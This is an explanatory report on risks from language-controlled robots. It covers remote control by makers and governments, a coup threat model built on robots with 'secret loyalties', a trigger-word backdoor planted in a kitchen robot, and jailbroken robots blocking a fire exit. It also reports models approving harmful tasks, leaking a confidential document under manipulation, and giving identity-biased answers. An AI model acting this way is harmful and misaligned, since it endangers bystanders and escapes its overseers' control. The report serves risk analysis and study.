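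Language control starts to matter when one person wants to use several machines. Someone with 20 remote-controlled robots needs 19 helpers to drive them all at once, and any helper can back out or call the police. If each has an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that all 19 go through with the plan is

$$0.9^{19} \approx 0.14$$

A person can misuse a robot without a helper if the robot can finish a spoken task by itself. Ordinary autopilot software already provides some of this autonomy by flying a hobby drone along a preset route without a pilot. A language model also lets the person give each robot a new task without programming it, provided the model complies and the robot is capable of the task.

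### Why a model on the robot is harder to supervise

OpenAI could stop the hobbyist because its model ran on the company's computers. Every request passed through an account that OpenAI could inspect and close.

When a model runs on the robot itself, its developer cannot see what the owner asked for or what the robot did unless the robot reports back. The developer also cannot take the model back, because the weights are on a machine in someone else's house. A developer could make the model check periodically for a valid licence, but the robot would then stop working in places without a connection, and being able to work offline is often the reason for running the model on board. If the weights are public, the owner can also retrain the model to refuse less and keep as many copies as they like.

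Owners can have good reasons to keep a robot offline. CIIRC's *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, guidance from a Czech university institute, recommends keeping Unitree's G1 humanoid off the public internet and running its language and vision models on a local computer. That is sensible advice for a hospital, but it would also suit an owner who wants to hide misuse. A connection that lets the maker stop a malicious owner also lets the maker control an innocent owner's robot. Engineers can reduce this conflict, for example by limiting the connection to switching the robot off, but the maker could still disable robots that people depend on.

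### What the maker can see and do

Digital signatures protect a maker's update service from outsiders but not from whoever holds the signing key, because a harmful update signed with that key passes the same check as a legitimate one.

Remote operation gives a company's staff more immediate control of fewer robots. The company 1X, for example, announced in 2025 that its staff could, with the owner's permission, steer its household humanoid, Neo, through chores it had not learned. A rogue operator could see inside the home and move the robot's arms, but could steer only one robot at a time.

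Unitree's older robot dog, the Go1, came with a connection that let anyone with a single management key control it remotely. In TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, the company explained that hackers had illegally obtained the key to an outside cloud service, which let them change programs on customers' robots, operate them and watch their video. Unitree called this a vulnerability and rejected the word "backdoor", which would imply that the maker intended the access. Whatever the intention, anyone who legitimately held the key could have done the same things without breaking in. According to Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), the company said that its later robots had never used this connection.

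### The 2025 audit of the Unitree G1

In September 2025, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues published an audit of the data the G1 sends to outside servers. They recorded ten minutes of traffic on 9 September, enough time for two or three of the status packets that the robot sent every 300 seconds. Each packet was about 4.5 kilobytes and included battery readings, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, and a list of running software services.

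The researchers call the robot a "trojan horse" for surveillance, which is a stronger claim than their recording supports. They found microphone, camera and laser-scanner data moving within the robot's software, along with software for sending video to the cloud, but wrote that they could not confirm that the robot was sending any of the data out.

Their figures leave a puzzle. A packet of 4.6 kilobytes every 300 seconds averages about 120 bits a second:

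$$\frac{4{,}600 \times 8}{300} \approx 123 \text{ bits per second}$$

Yet the paper reports about 1.03 million bits a second to one of the two servers, over 8,000 times as much. The higher figure may be a momentary peak. If the rate was steady, the robot was sending much more than the status packets, and a million bits a second is enough for modest video. The paper does not explain the gap, but a longer recording could show whether the rate was steady.

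Unitree responded to the wider security complaints on 29 September. According to Deep News, the company said its robots work offline by default and connect only when a customer sets this up. A connected robot may then send "basic product information" such as its serial number and health status. The captured packets roughly fit this description, since battery levels and joint temperatures could count as health status, but this does not establish that customers knew what they had authorised. Unitree said the data goes to servers in Singapore or the customer's own country, while *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), a longer report by Mayoral-Vilches, located the servers in China's network infrastructure.

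The audit has other weaknesses as evidence. Its lead author founded Alias Robotics, which sells robot security, and the paper ends by recommending the kind of AI defence the company develops. The paper also contradicts itself, printing several secrets hardcoded into the G1's software and shortly afterwards crediting the robot with having none. CIIRC notes that the public evidence about the G1's data comes mainly from these two studies and that nobody has replicated it at scale across firmware versions. The researchers did report their findings to the maker before publication.

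Owners who dislike the data transfers cannot easily turn them off. According to CIIRC, the studies describe encrypted configuration files and processes that restart automatically. Unauthorised modification also voids the warranty. Keeping the robot permanently offline stops the transfers, but the owner loses updates and remote functions.

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* reports that the G1's update service also receives commands from outside. This channel has drawn less notice than the status data the robot sends to the company, but it matters more for physical harm because commands can change what the robot does. Most connected products have such a channel, and its existence is not evidence that Unitree has abused it.

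### Governments and foreign-made robots

A government can order a company under its authority to hand over data or send an update. The US government acted on this concern on 28 July 2026, when the FCC (2026), which regulates radio equipment, put all foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" on its list of products that pose an unacceptable security risk. Companies need an exemption to import or sell new models. The government's stated reasons include the risk that hostile actors could "remotely commandeer" the robots or use them to watch Americans.

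*FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a guide by the law firm K&L Gates, explains that the category covers connected mobile robots that sense their surroundings and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including the charging station. Robot vacuums and lawnmowers can qualify. Cars, drones and fixed industrial arms do not, although separate US rules restrict foreign drones and cars with Chinese or Russian links.

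The government cited three incidents. One matches Sammy Azdoufal's accidental access to thousands of DJI vacuums. Another is the 2025 Bluetooth attack on Unitree robots. The third is an apparent backdoor in robot dogs that fits the Go1's remote connection. These are real failures, but independent researchers and tinkerers were behind the first two, and none is a known case of a government taking control of a robot. They show that outsiders could get in, which is a reason to demand better security from makers in any country.

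The case against foreign governments rests on their legal power over companies. The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters* reports the US argument that some countries forbid companies to tell customers about security flaws, which leaves governments free to exploit them. China has required companies since 2021 to report new flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours, and a 2017 law obliges Chinese organisations to assist with intelligence work. Robert Little, a robotics adviser interviewed in *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports* (Demaitre, 2026), said this authority over companies appeared to be the reason for restricting more than individual brands. Legal power to compel a company is good evidence that a government could exploit its products, but not that it has done so or plans to. The US government can also compel American companies to hand over data, so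 buyers elsewhere could ask a similar question about American robots.

Critics suspect an economic motive. Korea JoongAng Daily's *With Chinese humanoid robots banned from U.S., can Atlas chart a path* reports that China's embassy in Washington rejected the security argument and accused the United States of smearing Chinese companies. Kim Tae-hwang, a professor of international trade, told the newspaper that the United States had grounds for security rules but was most likely protecting its own industry. Evan Beard, one of the policy's strongest supporters, runs an American robot maker. Georg Stieler, a robotics consultant, told Demaitre that the policy could slow American research by cutting off cheap robots before comparable Western ones exist.

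The terms of the exemptions partly support the critics. Makers who want an exemption must submit a plan for moving production to the United States, along with details of their ownership and suppliers, according to Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026). A domestic factory may put the maker more firmly under American law, but it doesn't fix a shared password. By late October, the exempted products included a South Korean company's whole range of automated vehicles.

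Models approved before 28 July can stay on sale. *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026) reports that Unitree told investors in its share prospectus that its main existing products remained authorised. Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026) adds that a waiver permits certain software updates for such robots until at least January 2029. Makers therefore keep the update channel, which is the channel that worries the government most. Blocking updates would also block security fixes. The FCC can withdraw approval from existing models, but that would stop sales without disconnecting robots already in use.

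Other US measures are pending. A defence bill that the House of Representatives passed in July would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). In October the president declared imports of robots and industrial machinery a threat to national security. The declaration makes tariffs possible but, Mintz notes, does not yet impose any.

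From 29 December 2026, China will require export licences for certain legged robots with possible military uses, including some that can move at 20 km/h or more. CNA's *China imposes export controls on certain robots, Unitree shares plunge* reports that the rules may exempt many humanoids, although they cover related software. These controls may keep some capable robots from foreign armies, but they do not limit what the Chinese government can ask of Chinese makers.

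### Could automated forces make a coup easier?

A government can also misuse robots it owns. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a small group seize power, partly because the group would no longer need other people's cooperation. Their argument is about people who give harmful orders, not AI systems that pursue harmful goals of their own.

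A coup needs people to occupy the broadcaster, detain ministers and guard the streets, and these people can refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, the coup's leaders wanted elite troops to storm the Russian parliament building, but the troops did not, and the coup collapsed within three days. If machines did this work and obeyed whoever controlled them, a coup's leaders would not need to persuade troops.

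The earlier calculation about 19 helpers applies here on a larger scale. If a coup depends on 50 commanders who each have an independent 10% chance of refusing, the chance that none refuses is about 0.5%. If it depends instead on five technicians with the same chance of refusing, that figure rises to 59%.

Real soldiers don't decide independently, though. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers in a coup try to join the side they expect to win because they want to avoid fighting one another. Mass obedience and mass refusal are therefore both more likely than they would be if each soldier decided alone. An automated force also would not have to defeat the whole army. A few hundred machines that took key buildings might convince everyone else that the coup had already succeeded.

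Control of such machines could be open or hidden. A head of state might order the building of forces that obey no one else. Someone involved in development might instead plant what Davidson and colleagues call a secret loyalty, so that the machines serve an outsider while appearing normal. In a modest example of such hidden behaviour, Al Nahian and colleagues tampered with a Binghamton kitchen robot so that it behaved properly until it heard a trigger word.

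The argument assumes robots far more capable than those now on sale. Armed drones can kill people, but holding a ministry for a week also involves searching rooms, telling a surrendering guard from an attacker, and detaining people without killing them. The robots would also need charging and repair under fire. Humanoids have yet to work at scale in factories, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026), and a factory is a much easier place to work than a contested capital.

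Automation reduces the number of people whose cooperation a coup needs, perhaps very sharply, but not to zero. Technicians must keep even capable robots running, and units loyal to the government might jam the robots' signals or cut their power.

A language-controlled force could in principle restore some of the lost protection if its models refused unlawful orders. Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI systems not to assist coups. But a government that runs the models on its own machines can retrain or replace a model that refuses, as can an owner whose robot has the weights on board. The training would have to be combined with controls that no single leader can change, such as requiring several institutions to approve new software for armed robots.

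### How many robots each group could command

Makers, large operators and governments that can compel them could reach many robots at once, which a private owner generally cannot do. With the illustrative values used earlier, an attacker would need control of about 5,000 slow robots to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Buying that many robot dogs at $3,500 each would cost $17.5 million, and anyone with that much money and the same intentions has cheaper options. The main danger from a private owner is a single armed robot or drone, which could kill several people.

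Insiders could control a larger share of the robots than the earlier casualty estimates were based on. Those estimates are for an attacker who gains control of only half the robots within reach, but a company's own update might take effect on nearly all of them. For Waymo's 2,500 robotaxis, full control would double the estimate to 50 expected deaths, or 150 deaths and serious injuries combined.

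China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports that Unitree sold 33,294 robot dogs and 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025, or 38,926 in all. If about 13% of them were online and installed a harmful update, Unitree would control 5,000. Most of these robots are dogs, many lighter than a humanoid, so the number needed to injure 50 people could well be higher.

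A government can reach robots from rival brands because it can give the same order to every maker in its territory. Chinese companies shipped 97% of the world's humanoids in the first three quarters of 2026, according to The Straits Times. AgiBot and Unitree alone shipped about 9,370 in 2025. If all of those were online, full control of them would mean about 94 expected deaths and serious injuries on the same assumptions, well above California's casualty figure.

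Employees would still have to write and sign the update to carry out such an order, and investigators could probably trace the update to the maker. A government might accept those risks in a war. In peacetime, it has more to gain from spying through the robots' cameras and microphones, which works only while people have no reason to unplug the robots.

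## Can today's robots sustain harm without a person guiding them?

Some robots can now work for a whole day without human help if the job is narrow and repetitive. They are much less reliable at long, varied tasks in unfamiliar places. In 2024, Robey and colleagues saw no catastrophic risk, partly because robots were far from able to plan and carry out long missions alone. Such missions require planning, perception, dexterity, endurance and recovery from mistakes, and these abilities have improved at very different speeds.

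### Why long tasks fail

Suppose a robot completes each step of a task with probability $p$, the steps are independent, and one failed step ruins the whole task. Its chance of finishing $n$ steps is then

$$P = p^n$$

A robot that succeeds at 90% of steps finishes ten steps in a row 35% of the time and fifty steps 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, the figures are 90% and 61%. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a 2026 white paper from the Physical AI Safety Institute, a new non-profit, reports that published models for controlling robots typically succeed in 80–90% of trials in controlled benchmarks. Those rates are for whole tasks, most of them short, and the institute expects more failures outside the laboratory.

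Retries change the result a great deal. Let $c$ be the chance that the robot notices a failed step and can still try it again. If it keeps trying for as long as it can, its chance of eventually completing the step is

$$p + (1-p)cp + (1-p)^2c^2p + \dots = \frac{p}{1-(1-p)c}$$

The table keeps $p$ at 90% and changes only $c$.

| Failures noticed and repairable ($c$) | Success per step | Ten steps | Fifty steps |
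|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| Half | 94.7% | 58% | 7% |
| Nine in ten | 98.9% | 90% | 58% |
| 99 in 100 | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

Over fifty steps, a robot that succeeds at 90% of steps and can repair nine out of ten failures does almost as well as one that succeeds at 99% and can repair none. Better recovery could therefore make long tasks possible suddenly, even if the robot's dexterity improved slowly. The formula somewhat overestimates success, because a robot that misreads a label will probably misread it again on the next try, and retrying can't fix some failures, such as a broken glass.

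To retry a step, a robot must detect that the step failed. Google's planning model Gemini Robotics ER 2 can plan tasks that last several minutes and correct errors as it goes, according to Herald Business' *Google launches Gemini Robotics 2*. But in a Google test that divided a task's progress into five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100% complete, the model chose the right band 57.4% of the time. It did better at recognising when an action should end, with 91.3% accuracy (Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*).

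*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests that Anthropic published in July, found that newer Claude models outperformed older ones on simple control problems mainly because they did better on retries. Their first attempts were little better, but they learned more from failure. The learning was mostly short-term. When the researchers deleted most of the history of a robot-arm task and left only its opening and the last few moves, all but one of the models did about as well as before. Recovery from mistakes has therefore improved since 2024, but mainly for those that a robot can notice and correct within a few moves.

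An attacker may also need much less reliability than a company does. A company could not sell a robot that finishes a fifty-step job 0.5% of the time, but an attacker who gave that job to 10,000 such robots could expect about 50 to finish it. The other 9,950 would fail in front of their owners, who might raise the alarm before the 50 were done.

### Planning has improved most

The robot dog in the 2024 experiments most likely relied on GPT-3.5, and current models plan far better. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 programmed a robot dog from a laptop while a researcher approved its commands. The model completed four tasks, such as connecting to the dog's camera, in under ten minutes. In August 2025, the faster of two human teams had needed 181 minutes for them, with help from an older Claude model. The older model could not do the tasks alone because it got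 stuck connecting to the robot.

Claude Opus 4.7 still could not get the robot dog to fetch a beach ball. It could move the dog behind the ball and knock the ball roughly towards the starting point, but it could not correct the ball's path well enough to bring it back. People using a hand controller managed this after some practice.

A drone test shows how one weak ability can make a good plan fail. In Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, the drone had to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, divided this task into five parts: building a map, locating the drone on it, flying between rooms, detecting the person and following them. It tested 15 models in simulation, starting with GPT-4o, the model that planned for the wheeled robot in 2024. Newer models generally got further on every part.

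The best of them, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat a baseline set by engineers working with AI on four of the five parts when Andon Labs counted the best of ten runs. Its average run reached the baseline on only three. The company estimates that models' best runs are about six months ahead of their average ones. The best run is the more relevant measure for someone who can try repeatedly and needs only one success, but a business that depends on the drone needs good average performance.

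The real drone followed the person more closely with Fable 5 than with the baseline, but it could not get from one room to another by itself because errors in the model's map led to errors in location and then in navigation. The drone flew into a wall that the model had mistaken for a doorway.

The 2024 premise is most outdated on planning. A leading model can now break a job into steps, write the software and revise both after a failure, but it often fails to track the robot's location while doing this.

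### Perception: stairs, glass doors and missing people

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson et al., 2025) tested language models on a household errand that doesn't require a robot with hands. Each model controlled a small wheeled robot through functions for driving, turning, taking photographs, reading a map and sending messages. The full task was to collect butter from a kitchen, deliver it to a person and return to the charging dock within 15 minutes. Five smaller tasks tested the abilities involved. Six models attempted each task five times. Three people who didn't know the building or the tasks in advance also controlled the robot through the same functions.

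| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro, best overall | Best score by any model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which bag holds the butter | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until someone confirms the pick-up | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Complete the whole errand | 40% | 40% | 100% |
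| Average | 40% | | 95% |

With five attempts per task, a score of 40% is two successes, so small differences between models mean little. The gap between models and people, however, is too large to be chance. Claude Opus 4.1 got one of the better scores, 60% on route planning, but Sharrock and colleagues attribute this to luck, because the robot had drifted round a corner after repeatedly failing to drive through walls.

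The results also show that the compounding formula can underestimate success. Multiplying Gemini 2.5 Pro's five separate scores gives zero, because it scored zero on noticing that the recipient had moved, yet it completed the whole errand in two of five attempts. The full version was easier in some respects, since it didn't limit how far the robot could drive at once and let the robot ask up to ten questions. A robot that can ask for help may complete a chain of steps that it could not manage alone, but the person who answers is then guiding it.

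Some of the failures endangered the robot, and might have endangered anyone below it. The models tried to drive down stairs until the researchers told them the robot had wheels. After that, a model trying to warn people about some stairs moved closer to photograph them and drove the robot off the edge.

The Butter-Bench models are now more than a year old, but Berman and colleagues found similar weaknesses in newer models in July 2026. They gave the models a simulated robot dog with a ready-made walking controller and eleven navigation tasks, such as getting through a maze or returning home from memory. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 54 out of 100. A compass reading helped every model tested, which suggests that the models struggle partly because they don't know which way the robot is facing, a problem that is cheap to fix.

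The researchers asked models to walk a physical robot dog one loop around an office corridor using its camera, and every model failed. Some walked past the opening where they should have turned, while others turned too far and set off in the opposite direction. In another test, Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and charged at the door until someone stopped the dog. Claude Opus 4.6 judged that a small bin was safely to one side, then walked into it and dragged it for a couple of metres.

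For perception, the 2024 premise still held in mid-2026 for robots in unfamiliar buildings. That does little to protect people nearby, who could have been standing where the bin was.

### Hands lag, though less than they did

Robots' hands remain much less reliable than the models that plan for them. In July 2026, Google's Gemini Robotics 2, controlling a humanoid called Apollo, picked up objects from a table in 68.4% of attempts and from the floor in 45.7%, according to Innovation Post. With a more capable pair of hands, it succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. It closed a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts. These figures are Google's own measurements.

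The next version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, followed in November. Google tested it on more than 200 tasks and reported success rates 30–100% higher than before, depending on the task (Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026)). A similar improvement on the rubbish bag task would raise the success rate from 44% to between 57% and 88%. At 88%, a robot would complete five equally hard tasks in a row without retries about half the time.

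Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that makes models for other firms' robots, released π0.7 in April 2026. The model folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate on an industrial robot for which the company had collected no folding data, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. It did badly at unfamiliar tasks when nobody explained them. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that its success rate with an air fryer was 5% without instructions and 95% when a person guided it. It could not make toast from a single request because it needed an instruction for each stage.

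The jump from 5% to 95% suggests that a robot that cannot act alone can still be dangerous when a person guides it. The guide only has to see what the robot is doing and send it instructions, so an attacker with access to its cameras could guide it from another country. One person can coach only a few robots at a time, so the need for guidance limits how many robots an attack can use much more than it limits the harm each one can do. That limit may not last, because Physical Intelligence can use coached attempts to train a second model that gives the instructions in the person's place.

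Since October, Physical Intelligence has offered its latest models to other robot makers through a cloud service (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Customers can adapt a model to their own machines and run it on the company's servers. This makes robots already in use better at handling objects, but it could also give robots from rival brands the same weakness.

The newest evidence on Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, is more limited. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, reported a sixfold rise in success at chores about a month after Figure began paying people to film themselves doing housework. A sixfold rise could mean going from 2% to 12% or from 15% to 90%, and only the second would make a robot reliable enough to sell.

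Independent comparisons give context for the makers' figures. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition with 50 long household tasks in simulated homes, the winning team scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. The robots had to move around the home and use both arms, so the challenge was closer to real housework than a test of a single grasp. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a February review for the research group Epoch AI, found that no robot could clean a whole kitchen by itself, although several could do parts of the job. On a set of difficult manual tasks that included using a key, Physical Intelligence's robots averaged about 52%.

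Progress sped up in the autumn of 2026. In July, Berman and colleagues had language models directly steer a simulated arm, and the models completed between 0 and 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. By November, language models held the top two places in an index of robot-control benchmarks, ahead of every model designed specifically for robots. Playground, the company behind the index, attributes the faster pace to GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 (*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating*, 2026). On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system could finish in at least four out of five attempts rose from 17% in August 2025 to 25% a year later and 43% by November 2026.

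Playground sells evaluations of robot models, so it gains from interest in the subject, but it also reports that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved and that the robots are slow. A system that completes each task 80% of the time would complete five in a row only 33% of the time without retries. The 2024 premise therefore still holds for dexterity in most settings, but it needs checking every few months.

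### A full day of napkins

Robots appear to do better on endurance than on dexterity. A folding robot from the American company DYNA Robotics ran for 24 hours without a break or human intervention, folding more than 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate, according to Rivière and Denain. The company's robots then folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, at a 99% acceptance rate.

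This was sustained work but not a long-horizon task, because a badly folded napkin doesn't affect the next one. If the 850 folds had been steps in a single job that any one failure would ruin, a robot with the same skill would have finished the job about 0.6% of the time. The trial is good evidence that the hardware lasts and that the robot can keep repeating a task, but it provides little evidence about whether the robot could carry out a plan in which each action depends on the last.

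A second deployment involved more varied work and needed more human help. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in corporate buildings for more than six months. The company also acknowledged that many unusual situations required teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. The robots had one arm and took about ten times as long as a human to take out rubbish.

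In the Mercedes-Benz pilot that Google announced in November, Apollo 2 humanoids on working production lines in Hungary and Germany took metal brackets from bins and arranged them in the order each vehicle needed. Google reports a 96% success rate and says the robots corrected deviations without human intervention (Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026)). Kanishka Rao, a director at Google DeepMind, said closing the remaining 4% gap would be difficult. Carolina Parada, the company's head of robotics, said developers have to choose between accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many different things, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*.

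The Chinese maker AgiBot illustrates the same trade-off. In July its executive Yao Maoqing reported 99.99% success on an electronics production line. For a robot that can follow open-ended instructions and do common tasks out of the box, he treated 70–80% success as a future goal that might take 100 million hours of training data. The figures come from 董's *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

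Battery life also limits how long a robot can operate. Rivière and Denain put the limit at about two hours for the best four-legged robots and 10–20 hours for wheeled ones. A robot that can return to a charger by itself can work for longer, unless someone unplugs the charger. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, so a robot that depends on it needs a connection to them.

Robots that mainly move can operate for much longer than robots that handle objects. Caterpillar and Komatsu have deployed thousands of autonomous mining trucks that work continuously with little human oversight. The trucks follow fleet software rather than spoken requests, but they show that today's robots are not all unable to keep going alone. On endurance, the 2024 premise now holds only for certain machines, such as legged robots away from a charger.

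### Why an AI would still rather use people

The founders of the Physical AI Safety Institute concede that, for now, it would be easier for a leading AI system to get people to act in the physical world than to do the same thing with a robot, which they attribute to the difficulty of dexterous manipulation. This admission deserves more weight than the same remark from a robot maker because the founders want more research on robot safety, and it weakens their case for urgency.

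Alt and colleagues, who founded Convergent Robotics, take a similar view. They focus mainly on what could go wrong once robots are no longer limited by poor dexterity, but they note that models trained on large, varied robot datasets still fail at manipulation tasks they have not seen before.

The institute's example of an AI relying on a person comes from a lawsuit, which alleges that Google's Gemini gave a man the address of a storage unit at Miami International Airport and told him to stage a "catastrophic accident" that would destroy a truck and eliminate witnesses. The man waited, but the truck never came and he went home. The exchange followed a long conversation, and the institute knows of no evidence that current models pursue such goals unprompted.

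A human helper can climb stairs, open an awkward cupboard and improvise when the plan goes wrong, all of which robots do badly. But a helper can also refuse, and the institute worries that a capable robot would remove this obstacle. It describes a future robot that gathers the parts for a weapon, assembles them and places the weapon in a crowded area with no human involvement. Each stage would require many actions that depend on one another, several of them delicate, and the evidence from 2026 suggests that current robots would almost certainly fail at some point.

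The concession applies less to human attackers, who can already do physical tasks themselves. An attacker might want a robot because it can go somewhere they cannot, or because they would rather not be there. For those purposes, the robot only has to manage the part of the job that the attacker wants to avoid, even if a person would do the whole job better.

### Harm that takes only a few steps

Today's robots have almost all the abilities they need to collide with a person. If a collision takes two steps, finding a person and driving into them, a robot that succeeds at each step 90% of the time would complete both 81% of the time. Rivière and Denain explain that robots navigate better than they handle objects because small errors matter less in navigation. A robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room, but not when it grasps a glass. It could also be 10 cm off course when driving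 at someone and still hit them.

A robot can collide with people without any plan to do so. During the first round of Project Fetch, in 2025, a robot dog ran out of control and almost rammed one of the human teams.

Blocking a fire exit, one of the tasks in the 2024 jailbreak experiments, is fairly simple. The robot has to reach the door and stop, and it will still block the door after its battery runs out. Delivery robots already get stuck in the middle of roads by accident. The harm from a blocked exit depends on whether there is a fire, how many people are inside and whether they can move the robot. People could probably shove a robot dog aside, but a machine like Amazon's Proteus warehouse robot, which can move loads of up to 400 kg, might keep a door shut.

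In other cases, the robot acts only briefly and the harm comes later. Alt and colleagues give the example of a robot that hands a knife to a toddler. The robot's action ends when it lets go, and a safety system that detects only hard impacts would not register the handover.

A robot can invade someone's privacy with a single photograph. Sharrock and colleagues made a robot's battery run low, led the model controlling it, Claude Opus 4.1, to believe that the charger was broken, and offered to fix it in exchange for a picture of a laptop screen showing a confidential document. The model sent the picture. The harm to the document's owner would be the same whatever the reason. The Physical AI Safety Institute treats the result as evidence that the model's training to protect secrets did not carry over to a robot, while Sharrock and colleagues allow that the model may not have understood that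 the document was confidential.

Most of these short actions would hurt one person or a few people. But an attacker who controlled a fleet of thousands could have each robot do one simple thing within the same few minutes, and it would not matter that the robots cannot finish a fifty-step task.

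## What harm do these robots do in everyday use?

Even without an attacker, an owner's ordinary request can lead to harm if the robot's model misjudges a person or misses a danger. Researchers have tested for both problems, but mostly by asking models questions rather than by observing robots in homes. Injury records and lawsuits describe real events, but most of those events involve machines that don't take instructions in ordinary language.

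### Four chatbots and a wheelchair

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) asked four chatbots to judge jobs for an imaginary robot that had arms and could talk to people in person or by phone. They used the December 2023 versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, Microsoft's Copilot with GPT-4, Google's Gemini, and HuggingChat with Meta's Llama 2. The *International Journal of Social Robotics* published the study in 2025.

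The researchers wrote 31 harmful tasks, including theft, blackmail and intimidation. They considered four of them impossible to do properly, including identifying criminals by their appearance. Each chatbot rated every task twice, once for difficulty alone and once for both difficulty and acceptability.

| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable | Harmful tasks rated feasible | Times an impossible task was rated feasible (of 8) |
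|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| ChatGPT | 8 | 17 | 6 |
| HuggingChat | 10 | 13 | 4 |

All four failed because each gave at least one dangerous answer, which the researchers counted as a failure.

Moving people's mobility aids, such as wheelchairs, into a corner was the only harmful task that all four chatbots approved. This can leave a person unable to move, even though it sounds like tidying. A waiter might reasonably move a wheelchair after asking its owner, but the task did not mention permission, and no chatbot treated that as a reason to refuse.

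Whether the chatbots accepted a harmful task depended heavily on its wording. All four rejected "sexual predation" when it was named, but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted a description of a robot that regularly took pictures in a shower room. A filter that looks for the names of crimes would miss such a request.

The "feasible" column is weaker evidence than the "acceptable" one. A model that rates poisoning as feasible may be correctly describing what a robot can do without agreeing to help, although Azeem and colleagues count the rating as a form of approval. The question also affected the answers. The share of wrong answers, including refusals of harmless tasks, fell from about a fifth to about an eighth when the question covered acceptability as well as difficulty.

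No robot moved in any of these tests. The researchers describe their work as an analysis of language models in isolation, although King's College London's announcement, *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025), presents it as an evaluation of how robots behave. The researchers asked each chatbot each version of the question only once.

The companies have since replaced the models behind these chatbots, so the counts don't describe current products. But anyone can still download Llama 2 and run it on a robot. Repeating the questionnaire might make newer models look safer than they would be on a robot, because the leading models that Sun and colleagues tested in 2026 refused far more harmful requests in text than when they controlled robot arms.

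### How a stated identity changed the answers

Azeem and colleagues also tested whether a model treats people differently because of who they are. They used two models, an older version of GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, a small model that anyone can download. Each model received an unfinished sentence, for example about how far a robot should stand from a German person, and a list of possible endings: close, moderate or far. The robot would take the most probable one:

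$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \; p(a \mid i)$$

Here $i$ is the sentence, including the person's identity, and $a$ is one of the endings. If the researchers changed only the identity and the answer changed, the identity caused the change.

Language models choosing a robot's actions often treated people differently depending on their identity. When a robot needed help to cook dinner, GPT-3.5 preferred to ask a non-disabled person over a disabled one by an average of 67 percentage points, almost regardless of the disability. Mistral gave a probability of at least 70% to rating Palestinian, Muslim and Middle Eastern people as a high security risk. When choosing a robot's facial expression, it picked "disgust" for people described as Iraqi, Christian, Muslim or Jewish.

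Some results depended on a single word. GPT-3.5 expected a dirty room from someone described as "gypsy", a term that many Romani people consider a slur, but not from someone described as "Romani". Both models also tended to give low priority in a rescue to people described as white or able-bodied, so the bias did not always favour dominant groups.

The researchers compared the models by calculating how evenly each one spread its harmful answers across groups. A score of 100% would mean that every group was equally likely to receive a harmful answer. Mistral scored at least 61% on every task, while GPT-3.5 scored 20% or less on several combinations of task and characteristic. Mistral was therefore less biased by this measure, which doesn't account for how often a model gives harmful answers. GPT-3.5 hardly ever called anyone a high security risk, whereas Mistral gave that answer an average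 probability of about 40%. A guard robot that relied on Mistral would therefore have suspected far more innocent people, from far more groups.

Leaving identity out of the model's input would prevent some of this, but a robot can still pick up personal details from conversation. For example, a request to take "the Chinese customer's" order includes the customer's nationality. Requiring the same answer for everyone wouldn't work either, since some disabled people need more time or a different kind of help.

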